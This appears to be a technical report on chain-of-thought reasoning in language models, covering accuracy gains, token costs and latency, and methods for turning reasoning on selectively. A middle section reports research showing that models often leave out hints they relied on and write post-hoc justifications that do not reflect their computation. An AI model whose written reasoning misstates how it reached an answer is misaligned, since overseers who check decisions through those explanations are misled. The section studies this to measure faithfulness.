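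A direct answer to a multiple-choice question depends on one random choice of token. A chain of thought involves hundreds, and an unlucky one early on can change the reasoning that follows. Even a small error rate therefore matters when a question counts as correct only if the model gets it right on every attempt. A model that answers a question correctly 98% of the time has only about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of doing so 25 times in a row. Rare mistakes on many easy questions can thus cause a large fall in the number of questions with perfect scores.

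The report also covers three models with built-in reasoning. They reason under either prompt, so the comparison measures only the effect of asking them to think step by step. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right every time fell by 13.1 points, and the share it got right in at least 90% of runs fell by 7.1. The only significant improvement in such shares was for o4-mini, where the share of questions it got right in a majority of runs rose by 5.6 points.

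Asking models to think step by step also increased response time, by 35% to 600% (about 5 to 15 seconds) for models without built-in reasoning and by 20% to 80% (about 10 to 20 seconds) for reasoning models. Many models wrote out some reasoning without being asked, so asking for it made less difference. Meincke and colleagues still consider the prompt useful for raising the average performance of older or smaller models that don't reason by default.

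### Changing a step to see whether the answer follows

A reader can't tell from the text of a chain of thought whether the model used it to reach its answer. One way to find out is to alter the reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there.

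On GSM8K, they changed a number or swapped an operation, such as a plus sign for a minus sign. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, they used false statements, such as that the answer is clearly B or that the correct option can't be right. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy on the benchmark in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
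| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed the altered step more often on benchmarks that were harder for them, and Llama, the weaker model, followed it more often than Gemma on all three benchmarks. Difficulty had the same effect within MMLU, where all subjects share a format. Gemma gave a wrong answer after 7.5% of the changes in high-school psychology and 53.7% of those in global facts. Early changes caused more errors than late ones.

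The DeepSeek model, which learned from a reasoning model, rarely followed an altered step, and its results didn't vary consistently with difficulty. Jia and Mu changed the part of this model's reply that follows its built-in reasoning, so the model may already have reached its answer.

The comparison between benchmarks mixes difficulty with the kind of change, because only GSM8K had altered numbers, so Jia and Mu tested the missing combinations on Gemma. False statements on GSM8K led to a wrong answer 6.5% of the time, so neither kind of change causes many errors on that benchmark. Altered numbers in a hard set of arithmetic expressions from BIG-Bench Hard led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, 16 times the rate for altered numbers on GSM8K. False statements on those same expressions did so only 18.6% of the time. Difficulty matters most overall, but the effect of a change also depends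 on whether it involves the part of the work that the model is doing.

Some of the errors on BIG-Bench Hard were scoring mistakes. Two people checked a random sample and found an error rate of 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels for the same sample. That was still higher than on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%), so the benchmarks stay in the same order, with smaller differences between them.

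A wrong step did little harm on GSM8K because the model could go on writing afterwards. If someone changes the baker's 168 rolls to 158, the question still gives 14 trays of 12, and the model can put the right number in its next line. This is compatible with the large gains from written steps on the same benchmark, where models of Gemma's size can solve only about a quarter of the problems without them. The model needs to write steps, but it doesn't need that particular line to be correct. Jia and Mu call such a chain "decorative", which is too strong a word for arithmetic. On the hard expressions, Gemma was apparently much less able to recover from a wrong step.

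### Removing a step

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted reasoning steps instead of changing them. In one test, they removed one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and asked the model to answer the question with the remaining sentences in view. In a second test, they showed it the question with only one of the sentences. They tested 16 models, including several commercial ones, on up to six tasks, the simplest of which was to say whether a short film review is positive or negative.

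| Model | Reviews: answer changed after a deletion | Reviews: same answer from one sentence | GSM8K: answer changed after a deletion | GSM8K: same answer from one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
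| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

For most general-purpose models, deleting a single sentence of the reasoning rarely changed the answer. On CommonsenseQA, a deletion changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer in 6.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2's in 3.8%. Deletions changed answers more often when the evidence was mixed. For invented reviews with one clear cue, they changed the answers of Claude Opus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B in 3%, 8% and 18% of cases, respectively. For reviews with opposing cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, the rates rose to 35%, 28% and 30%.

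The models may have used their steps on GSM8K despite the low figures. The baker's solution might contain "14 × 12 = 168" and then "168 − 18 = 150". Deleting the first sentence loses no necessary information, because the second repeats the result.

Two models seemed unable to judge film reviews without reasoning. Kimi-K2.5 got 79% right with written steps and 3% without them. When Basu and Chakraborty tried three stricter prompts for a one-word answer, Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% and MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0% to 1%. They conclude that these models can't answer correctly without working through the steps.

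But a model that guessed would get about half the reviews right, so a score of 0% suggests missing answers rather than wrong ones, as with GPT-3's lowest score on StrategyQA. A model that reasons before it replies may, for instance, use up its token limit before it answers. Rewording the request wouldn't reveal this.

The results for o4-mini raise the same doubt. In the single-sentence test, the prompt still contained the whole review, yet o4-mini gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time. It's hard to believe that such a capable model reversed its opinion of almost every review. If blank replies counted as changed answers, they would make every step look necessary. A similar error occurred in the study's task of sorting news by topic, where a fault in the software that read the answers made 73% of deletions appear to change Claude Opus's answer. The corrected figure was 3.5%.

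Basu and Chakraborty conclude that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason actually use their reasoning steps, while most other models don't. This conclusion needs a new test that reports how many replies contained no answer. The results are more reliable for models that nearly always gave a readable answer, and those results are consistent with Jia and Mu's finding that single steps matter little on easy questions.

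### Using a chain and describing the computation

Both studies test whether the answer depends on the text, but they can't show whether the text truthfully describes what the model computed. For example, a model might work out 14 × 12 internally and then accurately report the result as "168". Altering that number may not affect the answer, because the model can do the multiplication again. Jia and Mu accept that a model can ignore an altered step and still have described its reasoning truthfully.

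A chain can also lead to the answer but leave out what decided it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to the question, such as an expert's opinion that the answer is B. According to Jia and Mu, Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when reasoning models used such a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models decide whether to call an outside tool. A simple probe of the model's internal state could often predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then shifted that state toward the other choice, which reversed the model's behavior in 7% to 79% of the examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The chain of thought often gave reasons for the new choice, but those reasons can't have been the full explanation, because the researchers had caused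 the change.

A model's written reasoning can be wrong even when its answer is right. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) asked models to work out a pattern from examples and apply it. The models often reached the correct answer after describing the wrong pattern, which suggests they partly answered as they would have without writing out steps.

How early a model settles on its answer depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, at each point in their reasoning. It used three methods: applying a probe, making the model answer at once, and having a second model read the text so far. On MMLU, the probe and the early answers were highly accurate from the start, while the second model couldn't identify the answer until later. The models had in effect chosen an answer but kept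 writing as if they hadn't. On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually, at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1.

Even on easier questions, some of the written reasoning was genuine. The models wrote that they were changing course, or had suddenly realized something, almost only in replies where the probe also showed a large shift in the expected answer.

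Later work makes the probe results less certain. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried a similar test on a 7-billion-parameter model and could not read the answer early. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject, the probe identified that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time. A probe can therefore pick up what the model is about to write instead of what it has decided. The model's size may also explain the difference, since Boppana and colleagues found that smaller models' answers became readable later. The early answers in their study, which don't rely on a probe, also showed the same contrast between easy and hard questions.

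Models also tend to keep writing after their answer has stopped changing. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that, on a group of difficult benchmarks, an average of 32% to 67% of the reasoning comes after the last change. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often switch from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step. The early part of a long chain can therefore lead to the answer while the rest has no effect on it.

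### What an explanation of an easy answer is worth

Suppose a model answers that Maya should hang her wet coat in the shower because a shower has a drain. This is a good reason, but the model would probably have chosen the shower without writing any reasoning, perhaps by association alone. The sentence about the drain shows that the model can justify the answer, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached that answer.

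This matters most when someone reads the explanation to check a decision. Basu and Chakraborty point out that European law requires certain automated decisions to come with meaningful information about the logic involved. If a model can classify an application immediately and then list sensible reasons, the list may satisfy a reader without revealing what the decision depended on. Changing the facts and seeing whether the answer changes is more informative. If the model still recommends the shower when the question is changed so that its drain is blocked and water is running onto the carpet, the drain probably wasn't the reason for the recommendation.

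When a model can't solve a problem without written steps, those steps are better evidence of how it reached its answer, because the answer must depend on at least some of them. A reader can check the calculations one by one and expect a mistake to affect the answer. This check has to happen before anyone acts on the answer, because these are also the problems on which a model is most likely to carry an error through to its answer.

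## What written reasoning costs and how to choose when to use it

A user who knows how much a chain of thought raises accuracy still has to decide whether it is worth paying for. Commercial models charge by the token, with one price for the text a model reads and a higher price for the text it writes:

> cost per question = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

OpenAI publishes a version of this formula with an extra term for cached input, which is text its servers have recently processed and stored. Cached input is much cheaper.

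GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list. The ferry problem with a short instruction comes to about 100 tokens, and the chain of thought to about 90. The cost is therefore

> 100 × $2 / 1,000,000 + 90 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0002 + $0.0009 = $0.0011

A direct answer of three tokens would cost $0.00023. A built-in reasoning mode can cost far more than either, because the Qwen3 models that Aggarwal and colleagues tested wrote about 1,500 tokens even on easy general questions. The table gives the cost of a million questions the length of the ferry problem and adds two Claude models at Anthropic's list prices.

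| Reply | Output tokens | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | $12 | $230 | $920 |
| Chain of thought | 90 | $55 | $1,100 | $4,400 |
| Long reasoning | 1,500 | $760 | $15,200 | $60,800 |

An output token costs five times as much as an input token on all three models. On each, the chain of thought costs about five times as much as the direct answer, and long reasoning costs about 66 times as much. These figures are rough because the models split text into tokens differently and some may reason even when the user wants a direct answer.

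Reasoning adds a much smaller share to the cost when the input is long. If a question comes with a 10,000-token document, Sol's input cost is $0.02. A 90-token chain adds about 4% to that, and 1,500 tokens of reasoning add 75%. But if the document is already cached, reading it costs $0.001, and the same 1,500 tokens cost 15 times as much as the input.

Users also pay for reasoning they can't see. In an example from Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, 312 of the 348 output tokens billed were reasoning. Hiding the reasoning or showing only a summary doesn't change the price. In a long conversation, some models keep the reasoning from earlier turns, and Anthropic then charges for it again as input.

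### Why longer replies take longer

A model can read all the tokens of a question at once, but it must write its reply one token at a time. The waiting time is therefore roughly the time to read the question plus the number of output tokens times the time per token. At 100 tokens per second, the ferry chain takes about 0.9 seconds to write, and 1,500 tokens of reasoning take 15 seconds.

In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) timed a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One forward pass over a programming problem took 84 milliseconds, while writing the solution took 2,584 milliseconds. In the Wharton tests, asking ordinary models to reason step by step added 5 to 15 seconds to their replies.

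Users can pay twice the price for a mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. At best, that would cut the 15 seconds to 6, which is still a long wait for an answer the model could have given at once. OpenAI charges less for some background requests if users can wait, taking 30% off the price if it has two hours to complete them and 40% off if it has eight.

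### Writing a shorter chain

Always-on reasoning incurs these costs on every question. One way to reduce them is to keep the reasoning but make it shorter. The ferry chain loses nothing essential if the model writes only this:

> 5 × 18 = 90; 6 × 9 = 54; 90 + 54 = 144; 144 × 4 = 576

That is about 30 tokens instead of 90, which more than halves the cost on Sol. Chain of Draft, a prompting method Silei Xu and colleagues proposed in 2025, prompts models to write brief notes like these instead of full sentences. It suits arithmetic because later steps need the intermediate results but not the words around them.

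A strict token budget is riskier. *HYPERTHINK* (Kim, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models with full reasoning, with reasoning held to a small budget, and with the reasoning mode off, which still let the models write a short step-by-step solution. The table shows accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | Full reasoning | Reasoning on a small budget | Reasoning mode off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 73.8% | 36.2% | 58.8% |
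| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | 52.6% | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B, GSM8K | 92.3% | 62.2% | 74.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B, MATH-500 | 88.6% | 46.8% | 70.2% |

The models did worst under the token budget every time, probably because they ran out of tokens before finishing their calculations, as with Qwen3-8B under a 512-token limit. For someone who can use only a few hundred tokens, an ordinary short solution is the better choice.

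Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared six such methods on two DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. A method that penalizes long replies during training shortened them by 25% on the smaller model and 9% on the larger, and accuracy rose by 2 points and 1 point. Another method, DAST, shortened replies more, by 42% and 33%, but accuracy fell by 0.6 and 3.2 points.

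Shortening a model's replies can leave accuracy almost unchanged on easy problems but reduce it on hard ones, so testing only on easy problems can miss the loss. One of the six methods averages a reasoning model's parameters with those of an ordinary model. On GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, this shortened the larger model's replies by 22% and barely changed accuracy (87.9% before and 88.4% after). On the harder MATH-500, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 72.6%.

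Kim and colleagues tried to replace long reasoning. Their method, HyperThink, adds a small network that reads the question and slightly adjusts some of the main model's parameters before the main model writes a short solution. In Qwen3-0.6B, it changes about 90,000 parameters, or 0.015% of the total. On GSM8K, HyperThink raised SmolLM3-3B's accuracy from 74.8% with its reasoning mode off to 84.8%, with about a third less computation. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.4%.

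They also report that Olmo-3-7B-Think did about as well on CommonsenseQA and BIG-Bench Hard with HyperThink as with reasoning, in 7% to 9% of the time. But they counted a question as solved if any of five attempts was right. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, random guessing would pass that test 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so this measure may not reveal much of a difference between HyperThink and reasoning.

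### Choosing by type of task

A shorter chain of thought still uses tokens on questions that don't need one. If reasoning helps with arithmetic but hardly helps with science questions, a user can turn it on for arithmetic and off for science.

Suppose half of a user's questions are like those in GSM8K and half are like those in ARC-Challenge, and the model is Qwen2.5-32B with the scores Kurtulush measured. For simplicity, the table assumes that every direct answer takes 3 tokens and every chain of thought takes 90.

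| Policy | Arithmetic | Science | Overall accuracy | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 39.9% | 94.5% | 67.2% | 3 |
| Always reasoning | 93.8% | 95.2% | 94.5% | 90 |
| Perfect selection by type | 93.8% | 94.5% | 94.2% | 47 |
| 10% of arithmetic answered directly by mistake | 88.4% | 94.5% | 91.5% | 42 |
| 10% of science given reasoning by mistake | 93.8% | 94.6% | 94.2% | 51 |

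Perfect selection scores slightly lower than reasoning every time because reasoning also helped the model a little on science, though not by a statistically significant amount. But perfect selection saves nearly half of the output tokens.

The last two rows each involve 50,000 mistakes in choosing when to use reasoning, out of a million questions, but the effects on accuracy are very different. Answering 10% of the arithmetic questions directly saves about $44 at Sol's prices and produces about 27,000 more wrong answers. Using reasoning on 50,000 science questions costs an extra $44 and produces about 350 more right answers.

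A user can decide between the two by comparing the benefit of reasoning with its price. Reasoning is worth using when

> gain × value of a right answer > extra cost of the reasoning

where the gain is a fraction, such as 0.539 for the arithmetic questions. The extra cost here is $0.00087 per question. Reasoning therefore pays for itself on arithmetic if a right answer is worth more than about 0.16 cents, but on science only if it is worth more than about 12 cents. With 1,500 tokens of reasoning and the same gains, the thresholds would be about 3 cents and $2.

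This is why a selector should lean toward reasoning when its prediction is uncertain. To stay within 1 point of perfect selection in this example, it can wrongly send at most 3.7% of the arithmetic questions to direct answering. This assumes the misrouted questions are of average difficulty. If most of them needed only two or three calculations, the loss would be smaller, because the model can answer over half of such questions directly.

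Choosing by question type works best when questions arrive already sorted, as when a company has one form for refund calculations and another for questions about opening hours. It is less reliable when someone has to guess the type from a subject label. Business questions in MMLU-Pro, for instance, were often calculations.

A rule that suits one model may also be wrong for another. Most models gain only a few points on MMLU from written steps, but the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 63.4% with long reasoning and 51.2% without it.

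Programming is an even clearer example, because a rule for when to use step-by-step reasoning would have to change with the model's size and training. Ghoshal and colleagues added "think step by step" to HumanEval problems for two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. The base version's score rose by 13.4 points, while the score of the version trained to follow instructions fell by 15.2. Longer replies hit the 512-token limit more often, but this wasn't the main cause of the drop, because accuracy also fell by 14 points among replies that finished within the limit. The score of the 7-billion-parameter instruction-trained version didn't change significantly.

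### Training a model to choose

A selector that chooses for each question can avoid some of these problems. One approach is to train the model itself to choose between a short reply and long reasoning, as Zhang and colleagues did with AdaptThink. They started from the two DeepSeek models, which reason at length on every question.

1. The original model answers each of 40,000 mathematics problems 16 times, and the researchers record its average accuracy on each problem.
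2. During training, the model writes another 16 replies per problem. The software makes half of them start with a typical opening of long reasoning, and the other half with a marker that ends the reasoning immediately. Without this, the model would never skip the reasoning, so it couldn't learn when skipping works.
3. Each reply gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the original model's average accuracy on that problem. A reply that skipped the long reasoning gets a bonus of 0.05.
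4. The training makes replies with higher scores more likely, including their first token, which decides between the two modes.

Suppose the original model gets a problem right 90% of the time, and the model in training matches that when it reasons at length. If its short replies are right 87% of the time, they score 0.87 − 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.02 on average, where 0.05 is the bonus for a short reply. The long replies score 0, so the model learns to skip the reasoning. If the short replies are right only 80% of the time, they score −0.05, and the model learns to reason. The bonus is thus the amount of accuracy the developer is willing to give up for a shorter reply.

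Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, used two stages of training.

1. The model learns to write both kinds of reply. It trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one long and one short, and each answer begins with a marker that names its kind.
2. The model then chooses the marker itself. A right short answer earns 1 point, a right long answer slightly less, and a wrong answer of either kind −1.

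The second stage failed at first. Standard training averages the signal over all the tokens in a reply, so the marker has about a tenth as much influence in a 5,000-token reply as in a 500-token one. Short replies therefore dominated training, and within 120 updates the model had almost stopped reasoning at length, whatever the problem. Fang and colleagues fixed this by giving the marker a fixed weight that doesn't depend on the length of the reply. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) describes a similar two-stage method, also designed to keep differences in length from destabilizing training.

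Both teams trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so their results are partly comparable. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Benchmark | Original model, as Zhang and colleagues measured it | AdaptThink | Original model, as Fang and colleagues measured it | Thinkless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0% (978) | 83.1% (480) | 83.5% (1,919) | 84.2% (624) |
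| MATH-500 | 80.6% (4,887) | 82.0% (1,782) | 86.1% (5,675) | 81.8% (2,555) |
| AIME 2024 | 29.4% (12,073) | 31.0% (6,679) | 28.0% (18,063) | 27.3% (7,099) |

On GSM8K, both methods cut tokens by at least half without losing accuracy, and both models chose the short reply for about 87% of the problems. On MATH-500, AdaptThink seems to gain 1.4 points and Thinkless to lose 4.3, but they started from different baseline scores and ended with almost the same one. Zhang and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens per problem, and Fang and colleagues must have allowed more, since their original model averaged over 18,000 on AIME. The lower limit probably cut off some of the original model's replies, which would make AdaptThink look better by comparison.

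Some of the savings come from shortening the reasoning rather than skipping it. Thinkless used long reasoning on every AIME problem but still wrote 61% fewer tokens. AdaptThink's gains in accuracy may come partly from extra training on mathematics. With no bonus for skipping reasoning, its average accuracy rose even more, by 5.5 points, and its replies became 33% shorter. With a bonus of 0.1, its replies became 65% shorter, and accuracy fell by half a point.

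Both methods have been tried mainly on mathematics with small models. On MMLU, where many questions require little more than recall, the AdaptThink models skipped long reasoning on only 16% of the questions. This was probably sensible, since the original models did much worse on MMLU without reasoning, but it limits how much the method saves on such questions. The replies still became 32% to 39% shorter.

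The short replies also contain reasoning steps. With the long reasoning switched off, the original models still wrote about 280 tokens on GSM8K, three times the length of the ferry chain. These methods therefore choose between an ordinary chain of thought and a very long one, and their results don't show that a model can learn when to write no steps at all.

### Choosing from outside the model

A router is a separate program that selects which model or mode should answer a question. It can work with models that the user can't retrain. Fang and colleagues tested a router in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model estimated how hard each question was, then sent the question to either the DeepSeek reasoning model or an ordinary model.

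| Benchmark | Always the reasoning model | Router | Sent to the reasoning model | Thinkless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5% (1,919 tokens) | 85.9% (563) | 2% | 84.2% (624) |
| MATH-500 | 86.1% (5,675) | 79.5% (2,748) | 25% | 81.8% (2,555) |
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% (18,063) | 16.7% (9,296) | 47% | 27.3% (7,099) |

On GSM8K, the router did better than Thinkless and used fewer tokens, partly because its ordinary model specialized in mathematics and was better at these problems than the reasoning model. On AIME, it sent fewer than half of the problems to the reasoning model, and accuracy fell by 11 points. Fang and colleagues point out that a separate router lacks information about what the other models can do. It can only estimate how hard a problem is in general, but the right choice depends on whether a particular model needs long reasoning to solve it.

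Reading the model's internal state could provide this information. Ghoshal and colleagues built a selector that does this for small programming models, choosing among 12 prompt styles. One style adds nothing to the problem, another asks for step-by-step reasoning, and others ask for things such as simple code.

They first ran every style on half of the problems and recorded which ones led to working code. For each problem, they also saved the model's internal state about an eighth of the way through its layers, after it read the problem but before it wrote anything. They then trained a small network to predict from that state which styles would succeed. For a new problem, the model runs one short forward pass, and the selector picks the style with the highest predicted chance of success. This adds about 3% to the time needed to write the code.

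The selector was most useful where step-by-step reasoning did the most harm. For the instruction-trained Qwen model on HumanEval, it solved 53.7% of the problems, compared with 34.1% when the prompt always asked for step-by-step reasoning. But the best single style solved 56.1%. Ghoshal and colleagues tested four models on two benchmarks, and the selector scored below the best single style in all eight cases. Only one of the differences was statistically significant, but half of the tests had just 82 problems. In four cases, the selector also did no better than giving the model the problem with nothing added.

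On that HumanEval test, at least one of the 12 styles worked for 78% of the problems, so a perfect selector would have solved that many. The actual selector closed only a fifth of the gap between the score with nothing added and 78%. Anyone with a sample of graded problems could instead try all 12 styles on it once and keep the best one, which requires no access to the model's internal state.

### Answering first and explaining afterwards

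After a user or a selector has decided against reasoning, the wording of the prompt can still make the direct answer more accurate. Sin and colleagues tell the model to answer immediately and then justify its answer. Software can stop the reply once the answer is complete, so the user pays for a slightly longer prompt but not for the justification.

The model writes the justification only after its answer, so any improvement must come from the instruction. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model told to justify its answer does some of the necessary work before answering. Asking for a summary afterwards helped less than asking for a justification, so being told to write more text doesn't fully explain the improvement. On graduate-level science questions, average accuracy was 32.6% when the model was asked for a summary and 35.9% when it was asked for a justification.

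Three commercial models gained almost as little on GSM8K as the open models did. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 48.9% to 49.9% and GPT-5.4 Mini from 52.6% to 53.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.6% to 60.3%. These models still fail on about 40% to 50% of the problems, so the method is no substitute for written steps.

Some gains elsewhere were larger. Haiku 4.5 rose from 60.9% to 70.6% on BIG-Bench Hard, and Qwen3.5 9B from 43.6% to 58.7% on the graduate-level science questions. With gains this large, it is worth checking that the models really did answer first. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 15.6%, is easy to misread because it is relative. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 1.44% to 2.88% on a hard mathematics contest counted as a 100% improvement.

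Sin and colleagues also trained models to justify given answers to 3,500 mathematics problems. Although the training never rewarded the answer itself, direct answers improved a little further in most tests. On GSM8K, the change ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 2.8. Because the method takes so few resources, it is worth trying on any question that a model will answer directly anyway.

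### Reasons to leave reasoning on

Using reasoning selectively saves money only if someone can predict which questions need it, and often nobody knows what users will ask. In the example with Qwen2.5-32B, suppose the share of arithmetic questions rises from 10% to 50%. Accuracy falls from 89.0% to 67.2% if the model answers directly, but only from 95.1% to 94.5% if it reasons on every question. Reasoning on every question therefore protects against a change in the mix that the model's operator may not notice until users complain.

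Mistakes can also cost far more than tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, 1,500 tokens of reasoning cost 6 cents. If a wrong refund costs a company $20, the reasoning pays for itself when it prevents one mistake in about 330 questions. On Haiku 5.5, the same reasoning costs less than a tenth of a cent and needs to prevent only one mistake in about 27,000 questions. Prices are also falling, and Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 did.

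Finally, building a selector takes work, and the ones tested so far make mistakes. The router lost 11 points on AIME, and the selector for programming problems never beat the best fixed style. A company with a few thousand questions a day might spend more on building and checking a selector than it would ever save. At Sol's prices, long reasoning on 5,000 short questions a day costs about $75, and an ordinary chain of thought costs about $5.

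Always-on reasoning is harder to justify when a service handles millions of simple questions, when someone is waiting for each reply, or when reasoning makes the results worse. Low token prices don't shorten a 15-second wait for the answer to a simple question. A service with a predictable stream of easy questions has the most to gain from direct answers and can test them most easily.

### Testing a choice on real questions

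Benchmark results can suggest which policy to try, but users should base the decision on a sample of their own questions with known answers. They should run each question with and without reasoning, taking the same precautions as in any measurement of the gain, and record accuracy, billed tokens and waiting time. The sample should reflect the real mix of questions, with extra examples of rare types where a mistake would be serious.

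With a direct answer and a reasoned answer to every question, the user can work out how any selector would have performed without running the model again. The most important number is how many questions the selector sends to direct answering when the model gets them right only with reasoning. Multiplying that number by the tokens the user would be willing to use to avoid one mistake lets them compare the selector's mistakes with the tokens it saves.

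A small sample can hide a selector's errors. If a selector wrongly sends none of 100 arithmetic questions to direct answering, its true error rate could still be about 3%. If written reasoning raises arithmetic accuracy by 54 points, that error rate would lower accuracy by 1.6 points. The user should set aside some questions for a final check, since a rule adjusted to fit a sample will look better on that sample than on new questions.

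Anthropic recommends a similar test for prompts that discourage reasoning, including a count of how often the model still reasons. Developers need to repeat the test whenever they change models.

### When reasoning can't be switched off

According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, users of the Claude app can't turn reasoning off for six models, including Haiku 5.5. Developers have more options with some of these. Sonnet 5.5, for example, has a setting that allows reasoning only between uses of outside tools, not before a reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists effort settings for that model from low to max, but none that turns reasoning off.

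The effort setting is the main control that remains. At Anthropic's default level, high, Claude almost always reasons before it replies. At medium it may skip reasoning on simple questions, and at low it skips reasoning whenever speed matters most. The setting guides the model but doesn't guarantee any particular number of tokens.

A developer can also change the prompt. Anthropic suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a single message, or telling the model at the start to reason only on problems with several steps. It warns that small changes in wording can alter the effect, and recommends lowering the effort setting first.

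Developers can cap output tokens, but the cap covers both the reasoning and the answer. If the model reaches it while still reasoning, the user pays for the tokens and gets no answer. The cap is best set well above what most questions need, as protection against an occasional extremely long reply.

Changing the effort in the middle of a conversation makes the model process the cached text again. In an example from Anthropic, this affected 3,546 tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, storing them again costs about 3.5 cents more than reading them from the cache, which is the price of about 870 output tokens. Lowering the effort for one easy question can therefore cost more than it saves. An instruction in the newest message to reason less leaves the cache intact.

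The remaining option is to send simple questions to a cheaper model. Developers can still switch reasoning off on Haiku 5.5, whose tokens cost an eightieth as much as Fable 5.2's. Even 1,500 tokens of reasoning on Haiku cost less than a direct answer from Fable. For easy questions, the choice of model can affect the cost more than whether the model reasons before answering.
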